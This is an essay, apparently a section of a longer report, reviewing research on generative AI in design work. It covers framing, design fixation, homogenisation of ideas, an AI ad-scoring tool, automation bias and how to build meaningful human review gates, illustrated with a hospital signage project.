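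With simulated users, AI produces the answers as well as the summary. Ramalingam and colleagues warn that organisations increasingly use AI agents to generate hypothetical user responses instead of doing research. This is cheaper, but they point out that being modelled is different from being listened to. They don't report how closely simulated answers match those of real participants, and without that comparison a studio has no basis for treating simulated answers as findings about its own users.

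The studio could run a small comparison by putting the same questions to simulated visitors and to 20 real ones, then counting the needs that appear in only one set. If one visitor in ten has a particular need, 20 randomly chosen interviewees have an 88% chance of including at least one such person. But like the sample of 20 web pages, the interviews would probably miss a need that only one visitor in fifty has. Simulated visitors could suggest some of these rarer needs.

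If a need appears only in a simulation, it remains a guess until somebody finds a person who has it. A larger simulation doesn't solve this, because a thousand answers from one model are not independent observations. If the model is wrong about how a wheelchair user gets through the main doors, it can repeat that mistake in every answer. Simulated users are more useful for drafting interview questions than for answering them. Real patients can also come back and complain if the studio misunderstood them.

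### What experiments show about the order

Much of the experimental evidence for having people start before AI comes from writing tasks. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of points supporting a claim about health. Half could use AI immediately, and half had to write at least three points of their own first. People who started alone produced points less similar to the AI's (0.65 against 0.90 on the study's measure of overlapping words). They also reported more autonomy and rated their ownership of the result at 5.0 out of 7, against 4.0 for those who could use AI immediately.

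The procedure explains part of the difference in similarity, because one group had three points before it saw any from AI. The group that started alone averaged 5.6 points and the other 3.9, but with so few participants this could be chance (p = 0.063). The variety of each person's points did not differ significantly either, and no experts judged their quality. The experiment supports having people work before they see AI's ideas as a way to keep their own ideas independent, which matters when framing a problem, but it doesn't show that the ideas are better.

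The effect of order may depend on how much time people have. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared early, late, continuous and no access to AI in an essay task. With enough time, people who worked alone before getting AI did best, and they were less biased towards their own side of the argument than people without AI. This fits the advice to write a frame and then ask for objections. Under time pressure, people who had AI from the start wrote the best essays. A studio with a review tomorrow therefore has some reason to open the AI tool first, so it is better to write the frame before the deadline is close.

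One recent experiment did use a design task, and its result seems at first to contradict the human-first advice. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 three-person teams 15 minutes to search for product ideas, 15 to select and develop them, and 10 to review the result. Experts rated the work of teams that had AI only during the search 0.62 standard deviations higher than that of teams that had it only during selection, and 0.83 higher than that of teams without AI. Having AI throughout brought no further gain.

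Early access to AI increased the pool of ideas from about four to about twenty, which teams then cut to fewer than three. Teams with late access reached the selection stage with about four ideas and spent 29% of their AI queries looking for new ones, compared with 11% for teams that had AI throughout. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but experts did not rate their work detectably higher.

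Huang and colleagues explain this with a model in which each idea's quality is a random draw and the team keeps the best few. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best three of four ideas average 0.6 and the best three of twenty average about 0.9, even if the AI's ideas are no better than the team's. Ideas that arrive after selection aren't filtered this way, so they lower the average quality and take time away from developing the others.

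The calculation assumes that the team can recognise its best ideas, which requires knowing what the design is for. In this experiment, the researchers set the task. A hospital that framed its problem wrongly could follow the same process and select the best of twenty answers to the wrong question. The result is good evidence for using AI before a team chooses among ideas, but the team can still write its own frame before it uses AI. Huang and colleagues also see no conflict with the writing experiment, since both groups in that experiment used AI before any ideas were selected.

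In the experiment closest to framing, which did not vary the order, Shin and colleagues asked 280 people with design experience to reframe difficult problems, either alone or with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they considered the best available in August 2024. Some read frames it had generated, some chatted freely with it, and some followed a nine-step method based on the work of design researcher Kees Dorst. The 15 expert participants who rated the frames found no significant difference in novelty or usefulness between those made with and without AI.

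With AI, however, designers who understood reframing well produced more novel frames than those who didn't, a gap that did not appear among people working alone. The less competent designers also felt less in control. The paper concludes that AI brings no benefit in reframing, which is slightly too strong, because the experiment could have missed a small effect and models have improved since 2024. The frames were also not measurably worse on average, which counts against the claim that AI damages framing.

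None of these experiments compared designers who framed a problem before seeing AI's version with designers who framed it afterwards. *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026) covers a similar subject, but all its participants drew up a concept unaided first, so it can't show whether the order matters. Having designers frame the problem first is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for it is indirect.

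### The case for using AI early

People who frame a problem without AI can frame it very narrowly. In the preface to the thesis, Sawant recalls Robert Moses, the New York official who left people out of his plans and whose roads and parks displaced communities and reinforced racial and economic segregation. A team that has never met a night cleaner or a deaf patient may not think of either when listing everyone who uses a hospital. An AI system asked for that list would probably include both.

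Designers also seem to welcome AI at this stage. In *How Generative AI supports human in conceptual design* (2025), 73.3% of participants said it had helped them define the problem and 86.7% said it had helped them generate ideas, while people still led the evaluation. The professionals in the design fiction study were more open to an agent while exploring than when they had a plan and a deadline. These findings cover what people found helpful or would accept, so they don't show that the resulting frames were better. *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test* (2026) suggests that early exposure to ideas may improve the work itself, because people who had seen highly creative ones later did better at inventing uses for objects, but that task is very different from deciding what a hospital needs.

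A rule that kept AI out until the brief was final would conflict with these preferences and stop AI from pointing out an omission while the team could still fix it easily. The advice from Ramalingam and colleagues doesn't require such a rule, because they ask people to commit to a view before they see the AI's, which could take an hour on a small project. AI can then help between the first draft of the frame and its approval.

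Inexperienced designers may need to work longer on their own before using AI. Ramalingam and colleagues report that novices are more inclined to accept AI output in the early stages, and in the reframing experiment, the designers who understood the method least also felt least in control with AI. A senior designer who has reframed dozens of problems could reasonably open the AI tool sooner, provided they have already written down their first view of the problem.

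If AI points out that the hospital's page omits night cleaners, some of whom may read the signs in a second language, the studio should talk to a few of them before reframing the problem. They may have no trouble with the signs, or they may have a problem that neither the team nor the AI considered. The hospital then decides whether the project should serve them.

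## Generating ideas and alternatives

Once the hospital has approved the one-page frame, the studio needs ideas to choose from. It could mark the floors by colour, guide people past landmarks, or rewrite the appointment letters so that visitors arrive at the right door. If AI supplies every option, a designer can still reject any of them but can choose only from the AI's ideas.

AI could narrow the range of ideas in two ways. One is design fixation, where a designer stays close to an example they have already seen and so explores fewer different ideas. The other is homogenisation, where different people's designs become more alike, for instance because they use the same AI systems. A reviewer can spot fixation in one person's sketchbook but has to compare many people's work to spot homogenisation.

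### AI images and design fixation

Designers became fixated on examples long before generative AI. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a review of where people limit innovation, describes this pattern in online design contests. When entrants can see the leading submissions, their work is better on average but much less original than work in blind contests.

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI images help designers break away from an example. Sixty people with some experience of visual design, many of them students, had 20 minutes to sketch avatars for a kind, intelligent chatbot. They all saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 distinctive features. Twenty had no other help, twenty could use Google Image Search and twenty the image generator Midjourney.

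The researchers measured fixation as the share of the robot's 14 features that reappeared in a sketch. They also counted each person's sketches, the different kinds of sketch, and how many other participants had drawn the same kind. The table converts the estimates from their statistical models into more familiar units.

| Measure | No help | Google Image Search | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example features in a typical sketch, out of 14 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
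| Number of sketches | Baseline | 39% fewer | 19% fewer |
| Kinds of sketch beyond the first | Baseline | 33% fewer | 25% fewer |
| Originality, from 0 to 1 | Baseline | 0.01 lower | 0.03 lower |

The evidence that Midjourney increased fixation is strong. The evidence that it reduced the number and variety of sketches is weaker, because the plausible range of effects includes zero. The researchers call the differences in originality negligible. Google Image Search increased fixation almost as much as Midjourney did, and its estimated effects on number and variety were worse.

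Ramalingam and colleagues present this experiment as compelling evidence that AI narrows design, but they leave out the image search result. A studio that banned Midjourney but kept collecting finished pictures for its mood boards might not reduce fixation much.

The prompts help explain what happened. Of the participants' 117 prompts, 78 used words from the brief or referred to robots, and 44% of the resulting images showed humanoid robots much like the example. Sketches also tended to contain more of the example's features when the images just before them did. If the hospital's designers ask for "clear, friendly hospital signs", they may well get signs like those hospitals already have.

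Participants who moved away from the example could still fixate on the AI's images. One typed "goddess" into Midjourney, then drew several similar women's faces that closely resembled the ones it generated. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement, and their fixation score does not measure it because it counts only features of the original robot. Another participant began with "dragon", moved on to an Einstein-themed robot and ended with an abstract design unlike the example, so how people use the tool also matters.

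The experiment used a May 2023 version of Midjourney. The researchers suspect that the images encouraged copying because they looked so finished, so later generators may not reduce fixation.

### Better stories that resemble each other

The best-known experiment on homogenisation is Doshi and Hauser's (2024) *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence adventure story. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning who had used AI.

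Stories by writers who could request five ideas from an AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories written without AI help. Usefulness meant suitability for the audience and potential as a book. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test gained the most, while those who scored highest gained little.

Stories by writers with access to AI were also more alike. On a 100-point scale, similarity rose by 0.9 points with one idea available and 0.7 with five. The scores of stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase was roughly a tenth of that range. Every AI idea on a given topic came from the same fixed prompt, so designers who write their own prompts might get more variety. However, the Midjourney participants often just repeated the brief.

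Later reviews support the general pattern. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people working with AI were more creative but that their ideas were less diverse. Results varied widely between studies, and only the choice of AI model consistently explained part of the difference in creativity. The same pattern appears with AI that isn't generative. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes research on 52,000 chess players who improved with feedback from AI analysis tools but converged on similar opening moves.

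*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. The studies compared people with a model working alone, so they don't show what happens when a designer edits or rejects the AI's suggestions.

### People and models on creativity tests

Creativity tests help explain how AI can produce good individual ideas that are too similar as a set. In the Divergent Association Task, a person or model lists ten words that are as different in meaning as possible, and software measures the average distance between them. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), led by University of Montreal researchers, compared the scores of 100,000 people with those of models released up to June 2025. Several models scored higher than the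 average person, but the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any model.

The models also repeated words across lists. GPT-4 Turbo included "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists and GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70%, whereas the most common word among people, "car", appeared in just 1.4%. Lists that share a word can each score very well, but together they offer less choice than their individual scores suggest. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, which controls how random its output is, it repeated words less and outscored 72% of people.

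Earlier studies were more favourable to AI. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people on the same test. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) found GPT-4 more original than 151 people across three tests. These results depend on the settings and on which people the model is compared with. A model that beats the average person may still lose to the most creative people, whom a studio would hope to hire.

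Larger models may make little difference. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* covers 35 models with up to 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and reports smaller gains as models grow. But *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) questions whether the word test measures creativity in models, because in people it mainly captures novelty. Listing unrelated words doesn't test whether an idea is useful, such as whether a design helps people find the X-ray department.

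### Newer evidence from stories and websites

In an October 2026 experiment, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues asked where one person can help most when AI does the rest of the work. They divided story writing into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and gave each stage to a different person or AI agent. Raters gave the all-AI stories an average of 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, compared with 4.35 for the all-human stories. But the all-AI stories scored only 0.19 for diversity, compared with 0.53 for the all-human ones. Two of the AI stories, for example, shared a plot about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

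When a person wrote the plan and AI did the rest, the stories were more diverse than all-AI stories and just as creative. When a person made the revisions, diversity also increased but creativity fell. Having a person write or review in the middle of the process made much less difference to diversity.

This supports leaving the direction to a person, but the participants were not professional writers. The gap in diversity could also be smaller with other AI models, because the study used GPT-4 Turbo, which kept listing "ocean" and repeated itself more than the other models whose repeated words the Montreal team analysed.

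Evidence from visual design is newer and harder to interpret. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) studied 73 websites graduate students made for different real businesses, from taco trucks to wedding photographers. The course recommended Lovable, which builds a working site from a written description, and the grading explicitly rewarded designs that avoided a generic AI look.

Software comparisons of the homepages estimated the effective number of distinct designs at six to twelve, depending on the method. In one analysis, 21 sites, including those of two IT firms and a barber, shared a layout with a banner above a grid of cards. The students' sense of control had no detectable relation to how unusual their sites were. In a preliminary analysis of nine recorded work sessions, only 3.4% of the students' spoken judgements mentioned originality.

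The study had no comparison group working without AI, and the students shared lectures, examples and an assignment. Boussioux and colleagues also cite research finding that websites had been growing more alike since 2007. The 73 sites therefore show that designs can converge even when clients differ and makers feel in control, but not how much of the convergence AI caused.

### Individual gain and collective loss

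AI can raise the average quality of designs and still make the best one worse if it reduces the number of different concepts. Suppose ten studios each design signs for a different hospital, and every concept is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 10. On average, a concept will score 5 and the best of the ten will score about 9.1. Now suppose all ten studios use the same AI system, which adds a point to every concept but leaves them with only three different concepts between them. The average rises to 6, but the best score falls to about 8.5.

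Each hospital can expect a better design than before, but anyone who could have learned from the best one, such as a health service choosing a single system for all ten sites, is worse off. How much worse off depends on how far the concepts converge. If the studios had five different concepts instead of three, the best would score about 9.3, and using AI would have reduced variety but not quality.

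A studio that gave up AI to protect variety would lose a point on its own work, while most of the benefit would go to others. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that make sense for each person leave the group worse off. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) cites modelling in which this kind of AI use spreads because it benefits individuals, although it reduces the variety that groups need. The studio may not notice the loss of variety, because it rarely sees its rivals' drafts and its client sees only the finished signs.

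Clients may also prefer a typical design at first. According to research that Boussioux and colleagues cite, people initially like typical designs more, and these can sell better, but unusual designs gain the advantage after repeated exposure. A studio therefore has less reason to avoid a typical design for a one-week sale banner than for an identity that a company will use for ten years.

If ten designers in a studio use the same tool and all propose versions of colour-coded floors, the studio has fewer distinct options and bears that loss itself. AI can also give a small team more ideas. In one experiment, three-person teams went from about four ideas to about twenty. Twenty ideas of five kinds still offer more choice than four unrelated ones. A studio should therefore count the kinds of idea rather than the images.

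### What a rejection rate does not show

Zaha Hadid Architects was reported in 2023 to take forward 10 to 15% of its AI images, which Ramalingam and colleagues treat as a sign of human leadership. But their audit table classes picking from AI-generated options as minotaur, and the firm chooses its concept images this way. Its architects also write the brief, so the firm partly fits both descriptions.

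The rejection rate doesn't show which description fits better. Suppose two studios each generate 200 images for the hospital and reject 176, or 88%. The first has already decided to guide people by landmarks, and it rejects images that would not help a visitor find a landmark. The second asks for striking hospital signs and keeps whatever it likes. Only the first studio chose a direction before it saw the images.

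Discarding most of a set of images does not necessarily leave a varied choice. If 180 of 200 images show colour-coded floors, a random selection of 24 would include about 22 of them. Strict selection can improve quality if the team recognises good work, but it can't add an approach missing from the set.

According to Ramalingam and colleagues, the firm's prompts combined the name "Zaha Hadid" with spatial qualities and the uses a building must serve. This is some evidence that the architects set the direction, because they were asking for a particular architectural language. But the prompts could equally reflect fixation on the firm's own past work. Keeping one image in eight is consistent with both explanations.

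A studio that wants to show who led could keep a dated note of the direction it chose before generating images. It could also record whether it changed the inputs after a poor batch and whether any shortlisted option began as somebody's own drawing. At the London studio with the two hundred facades, the junior architect's ideas about the square would not have met the last criterion, because the shortlist had no place for them.

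AI can therefore supply options, but a person should choose the direction, and the options should include ideas from other sources. At the hospital, the choice between colours, landmarks and better letters would be reserved for people. The studio could let AI make variations within the chosen direction, because none of them takes effect until somebody selects it.

### How audiences respond

A studio may also have commercial reasons to limit AI's share of the ideas. Ramalingam and colleagues report that the fashion brands Collina Strada and Baggu faced a backlash over AI-generated prints that audiences called "soulless". They say customers are "voting with their feet" but give no sales figures. They also cite one study in which consumers generally didn't see AI-generated fashion as authentic or high quality, and another in which people responded better to luxury fashion that humans and AI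 created together than to AI-only designs, apparently because human involvement signalled creative effort.

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, raters gave higher scores to stories by writers with access to AI before they knew about that access. Once they knew, they cut the writer's claim to ownership by at least 25%, although most still considered using AI ethical and the result a creative act. This suggests that AI can improve a work while reducing the credit its maker receives. People who use a design, such as a patient following signs to the X-ray department, will probably care more about whether it works than about who gets credit. But the loss of credit gives a studio a motive to hide its use of AI, or to call a design "co-created" when a person only picked it from a finished set.

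### Sketching first, varying sources and timing AI

For the hospital, three designers could each sketch ten rough ideas alone before anyone opens an image generator. The best support for this is Li and colleagues' finding that human planners made AI stories more diverse without making them less creative. In the earlier writing experiment, people who began alone also produced points that overlapped less with the AI's. Neither study involved sketching, though. Designers can also become fixated on their own first idea, which is a reason to have several people sketch separately and to keep example pictures out of the brief.

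Some direct evidence supports varying the sources. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving AI different personas can make people's ideas less alike. But *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies of variety across groups cover only a few fixed combinations of AI agents, tasks and users, so a remedy that works in one setting may not work in a design studio. Switching from Midjourney to image search is unlikely to be enough, because their effects on fixation were so similar.

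The studio could look at more distant sources, such as ferry terminals or old maps, and use rough or incomplete images. In their later design fiction paper, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues list incomplete examples and remote ideas among the remedies that fixation researchers discuss. Two small groups could also work apart for a day before comparing ideas, since groups that agree too early lose independent solutions. Someone who doesn't know where the sketches came from can check whether any of this worked by sorting them into kinds and counting how many kinds there are.

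The best time to bring in AI may depend on whether a studio wants variety or quality. Boussioux and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI made ideas more alike when people used it to generate them, but largely didn't when people had the ideas and used AI to refine them. For variety, that favours bringing in AI later. But the three-person teams did better with AI during the search for ideas than with AI only during selection.

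A reasonable compromise is to sketch without AI in the morning, use it to add and vary ideas in the afternoon, and stop generating ideas before the team starts to choose. Nobody has tested this schedule on a design project, so a studio could try it on one and count the groups of similar ideas from the morning and from the afternoon.

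## Choosing a design and reviewing AI output

Suppose the hospital's designers finish their search with forty sign concepts, some their own and some from AI, and must choose one. Software could score all forty within minutes, but how far the designers can rely on those scores depends on the kind of choice they are making.

### What a score can settle

Some design choices have a measurable goal. If the hospital wants visitors to reach the X-ray department quickly, the studio can time people following two trial signs. The sign that gets them there faster is better for that purpose, whoever designed it. Energy use and clicks on an advertisement can also be measured. When software predicts such results, people can compare its predictions with what happens and learn how far to trust it.

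Other choices are between values, such as dignity, identity or beauty. Examples include what to call the psychiatric department on its signs and whether the entrance should look like the rest of the city. Measurement can still inform these choices. If a trial found that 12 visitors in 100 got lost with a gentler name and 5 with the plain one, the hospital would still have to decide whether the extra privacy justifies seven more lost visitors in every hundred.

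The team can also use a score to rule out options. Once the hospital decides that people with poor eyesight must be able to read every sign, software can remove the concepts with too little contrast, and the team can choose among the rest.

Combining both kinds of choice in one score causes problems. Suppose concept A scores 80 for speed and 60 for appearance, and concept B scores 60 and 90. A wins by 74 to 69 if speed counts for 70% of the total, but B wins by 75 to 70 if the two count equally. Whoever set the weights made the decision, perhaps without having seen either concept. The appearance score may also record only what a group of visitors liked on one afternoon.

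A quick way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask what result could later prove the choice wrong. For an advertisement meant to attract clicks, that result would be too few clicks. With the name of the psychiatric department, people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about which name is right.

### Designing to beat a score

Online advertising has gone furthest in using scores to choose designs. Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, interviewed 12 graphic designers at a Japanese company of about 200 people that has used an AI system since 2020. The researchers give the system the pseudonym AdScoreAI. It uses an advertisement's image or video, text and details of the target audience to predict how well it will perform on measures such as the share of viewers who click. Designers see a single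 score with no explanation.

Designers can submit a new design only if it scores higher than the best-performing advertisement now running in the same campaign. They call a higher score a win, and after a loss they have to keep revising, even if the design looks good. They can hold back a winning design that looks bad. At each step they upload several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. They submit around nine designs a day, at roughly 50 minutes each, and normally no other designer looks at the work before it goes to the sales department.

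One designer said the process of thinking was "completely reversed". Designers used to picture the finished advertisement and work backwards from it, but with AdScoreAI they start without an end in mind and build on whatever scores well. Another had stopped choosing materials by personal taste because doing so defeated the purpose of using the AI.

Many of the designers adapted by relying on the score for effectiveness and judging visual quality themselves. One of the most experienced designers, who had worked there before AdScoreAI was introduced, could not accept this division because to them appearance and effectiveness were inseparable. This designer had seen a picture of the Earth exploding score highly in a campaign aimed at women.

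The others had good reasons to value the score, which ended long deliberation over small choices and gave one designer the confidence to propose a bold idea. The same designer pointed out that a woman in her twenties can't rely on her own taste when she designs for men in their sixties. But some designers cited the score when the sales team asked them to explain a design, and one of them admitted that AI was doing part of the thinking that designers should do.

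Ten of the twelve complained about the time they spent on small adjustments to get a win, meaning a predicted score above the benchmark. Some of those wins may also be luck, because every prediction contains some error, and a small change to a design can change the error without making the advertisement any better. If each change has a one in five chance of lifting the score above the benchmark by luck, a designer who tries ten changes has an 89% chance of at least one win. With a limit of three tries, the chance falls to 49%. This may partly explain why, as one designer had noticed, almost all submitted work beat the benchmark's score but some of it then performed worse than the benchmark.

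Three of the four researchers work for the company that built AdScoreAI, and Ogawa and colleagues acknowledge that the designers who disliked the tool most may have left. The interviews are good evidence of how a compulsory score changes the work. They contain no performance data, so they can't show whether the advertisements improved.

### Whether AI improves advertisements

Trials with real audiences give some support for using AI. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI systems that suggest wording to advertisers. One was trained to imitate good advertisements, and the other was also trained on the past performance of real ones. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, the system trained on performance raised the click-through rate by 6.7% compared with the other system. Both groups used AI,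 so the test shows the value of training on a measurable goal but gives little evidence of how AI compares with human copywriters.

Ju and Aral came closer to that comparison in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, also from 2025. They had more than 2,000 people make advertisements for a think tank, either with another person or with an AI agent, and then ran a sample of the ads online for about five million views. People working with AI produced more and wrote better text, while pairs of people made better images. The two groups' ads performed about equally well overall, so a client paying by the hour would favour AI for its higher output.

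A studio can reasonably let AI choose between versions of an advertisement when it can test them cheaply and withdraw them the same day. Advertising platforms already do something similar when their algorithms decide which version each viewer sees, which is why the Japanese company values having many variations. People still have to decide which claims the advertisement may make and whom it may depict. Clicks don't measure whether viewers felt misled afterwards or whether the brand will be worth less in five years.

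### Why a person's approval can be empty

When an AI proposes a decision and a person approves it, the studio relies on that person to notice when the proposal is wrong. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this using MIT Solve's annual competition for social enterprises. In the experiment, led from Harvard Business School, 228 people screened 48 real health proposals, with a timer of two and a half minutes for each.

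They made some decisions alone, some with a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with both the recommendation and a written rationale. Three of the five criteria were factual, such as whether a prototype existed. The other two called for judgement, including whether a proposal was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

People working alone agreed with the AI's decision 54% of the time, compared with 73% when they saw a bare recommendation and 75% when it came with a rationale. The rationale made a bigger difference when the AI rejected a proposal on a criterion that called for judgement. People working alone passed 76% of those proposals. A bare recommendation lowered that by 20 percentage points, and a recommendation with a rationale lowered it by 32. On factual criteria, the rationale had no detectable extra effect. Experts shifted toward the AI's decisions about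 as much as students did.

Following AI advice isn't a problem if the advice is good. In a later version, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, found that people given AI recommendations, with or without rationales, chose better than people without AI help. The paradox in the title is that rationales, meant to help people supervise AI, made them defer to it more without improving their choices. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a further revision in which only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Rationales led evaluators to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The versions differ on whether AI advice with a rationale is better than no advice, but neither found any benefit from adding the rationale.

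When the evaluators deferred to the AI, they were also unknowingly deferring to the researchers who had set its pass mark. The researchers chose 75% because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries, and they call that threshold somewhat arbitrary. A studio that buys software to rate designs should ask who set the pass mark and why.

An AI tool can give a wrong reason for a right decision. MIT Solve later used an AI screening tool in its real competition and checked the tool's work. According to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, when both the tool and people failed a proposal, people found at least one of the tool's stated reasons incorrect 53% of the time. If software rejects a hospital sign for poor contrast when the fault is the wording, the designer will fix the contrast and send back a sign that still misleads people.

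Other experiments also show AI recommendations influencing people's choices. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) reports that people screening résumés without AI chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates, but closely followed AI recommendations when they saw them, whichever group the AI favoured and however strong its bias.

A reviewer's success rate can hide the influence of AI recommendations. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates how well people tell good cases from bad ones from how much evidence they require before saying yes. Recommendations lowered how much evidence people required, although their overall performance stayed the same. People who knew more about the task told cases apart better, but their threshold moved just as much, so choosing a senior reviewer is only a partial defence against this bias.

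### Six ways to interrupt automation bias

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tried to make people think before they accepted a suggestion. They asked 108 people to choose suitable meals for someone with diabetes. For each of 20 questions, participants answered alone, then with an AI suggestion, and then with one of six additions:

- a written explanation
- a picture that highlighted what the AI had relied on
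- the AI's confidence, beside an estimate of the participant's own
- a request that participants rate their own confidence and guess the AI's
- questions from the AI about its suggestion
- a chart comparing the AI's past results with the participant's

People changed their answers about as readily when the AI's suggestion was wrong as when it was right. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had got right on their own (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%).

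Of the six additions, showing confidence levels had the clearest benefit. It significantly improved accuracy and helped people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Asking people to rate confidence and having the AI ask questions did not significantly improve accuracy. The results for written and visual explanations are hard to use because the paper is inconsistent about which of the two helped.

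With 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Everyone had also answered each question twice before the addition appeared, and one participant said they had already made up their mind by then. Questions might work better before a person sees any suggestion. For a studio, confidence levels make most sense where somebody can check them. If software is 90% confident in each of a hundred daylight calculations, about ninety should be right. Confidence levels make less sense for judgments such as whether a lobby is dignified, because nobody can count how many are right.

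### When adding a person makes results worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone. There were losses in decision tasks but gains in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two improved results when people outperformed AI, but made them worse when AI outperformed people.

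The meal experiment fits this pattern. Based on the published counts, people answered 64.6% of questions correctly alone and 67.5% after seeing the AI's suggestion, while the AI alone was right 77.5% of the time. The advice helped a little, but someone who accepted every suggestion would have done better. Advice also improved people's decisions in the MIT Solve experiment, which is more recent than the meta-analysis. That experiment mainly compared people who received advice with people working alone, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a person and an AI together can do worse than the better of the two alone.

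This is the strongest evidence against requiring a person's approval everywhere. If software predicts clicks or daylight better than the studio's staff do, compulsory approval may add cost and error, and the studio would do better to delegate the decision to the software. The gains in creation also support letting designers use AI to make designs, even where they shouldn't use it to choose between them.

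The meta-analysis offers little guidance on choices between values, such as what to name the psychiatric department, because nobody can say which partner's choice is more accurate. Averages can also hide a rare, serious mistake. An interpreter who spoils two good translations but catches the sign that sends emergency patients to a locked door lowers the average but is still worth paying. The experiments also may not resemble studio work very closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks.

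### How long a review takes

Careful review takes time. At two minutes each, the London studio's two hundred facades would take 6 hours and 40 minutes to review. A one-hour meeting would leave 18 seconds for each. The people screening health proposals had more than eight times that long and still moved towards the AI's recommendations. Time pressure probably makes this worse, since *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites earlier research in which people relied more on an AI's initial suggestion when they had less time to decide.

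Four reviewers could split the 200 facades and finish in 100 minutes, but each would see only fifty. Reviewing just 24 options together, at two minutes each, would take 48 minutes and leave 12 for discussion. But whoever cuts the 200 options to 24 makes most of the choice, and if software does this by score, the reviewers only approve the result of the software's selection.

The team can keep more control by using software to remove only the options that fail a stated minimum, such as a planning rule. People then sort the rest into kinds, as they did with the early ideas, and examples of each kind go to the meeting. A few of the 24 places should go to designs picked at random from those the software removed, in case the minimum excluded a good one.

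*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people oversaw an AI system that graded tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. Later, they proposed checking only a subset where mistakes were more likely or mattered more, such as tests given no points or students whom the AI had narrowly failed. A design team could look most closely at unusual concepts and those just below the cut. The team would still need the random picks, because its guesses about where the AI makes mistakes may be wrong.

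At the Japanese advertising company, a second designer who spent five minutes reviewing each of a colleague's nine daily designs would need 45 minutes, almost as long as it takes to make another advertisement. The company may reasonably decide against this review for a banner that runs for a week. The hospital's signs will hang for years, so five minutes spent reviewing each design would be easy to justify.

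### What a real review gate needs

A review gate is a fixed point at which work stops until someone with the authority to reject it has examined it. BIMA, a British digital industry body, requires such gates, but a studio can formally have one without giving the reviewer a real chance to reject the work. The easiest way to check for this is to look at the schedule. If the sign maker is booked for Friday morning and the review is on Thursday evening, the reviewer can't reject the design without the studio missing its booking. The studio should therefore schedule enough time to review the work and redo it if necessary.

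The reviewer also needs criteria that don't come from the AI. For the signs, the studio can write these criteria from the approved one-page frame before anyone sees the concepts: a visitor who reads little English can find the X-ray department, a person in a wheelchair can read the sign from the main doors, and nothing on the sign reveals why a patient has come. The reviewer writes down a provisional verdict on each concept before seeing any score or recommendation. In interviews, several of the people who screened health proposals asked to work in this order, although Lane and colleagues caution that it would take more time and effort.

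After that, the AI's recommendation can serve as a second opinion. The reviewer can move on quickly if it matches their verdict, but should look at the design again if it doesn't, because a fluent rationale may be persuasive without being true. A reviewer who changes their verdict can write one line about what they had missed in the design.

People reviewing AI output must be able to reject more than single options. The junior architect in London needed permission to reject all two hundred facades and revise the inputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a similar range of powers in its example of an AI system that assesses applicants. One overseer can ignore the AI's evaluation of an applicant and judge independently, while others can switch off the evaluation altogether. In a studio, somebody should be able to suspend a tool that keeps producing the same fault, without first having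 to persuade the person who bought it.

One sign may need two reviewers, an interpreter to check the wording and a designer to check the legibility. Their legal responsibility is a separate matter, since a reviewer can be fully responsible for what they approve even if they had only 18 seconds to review it.

### Checking the reviewer with planted faults

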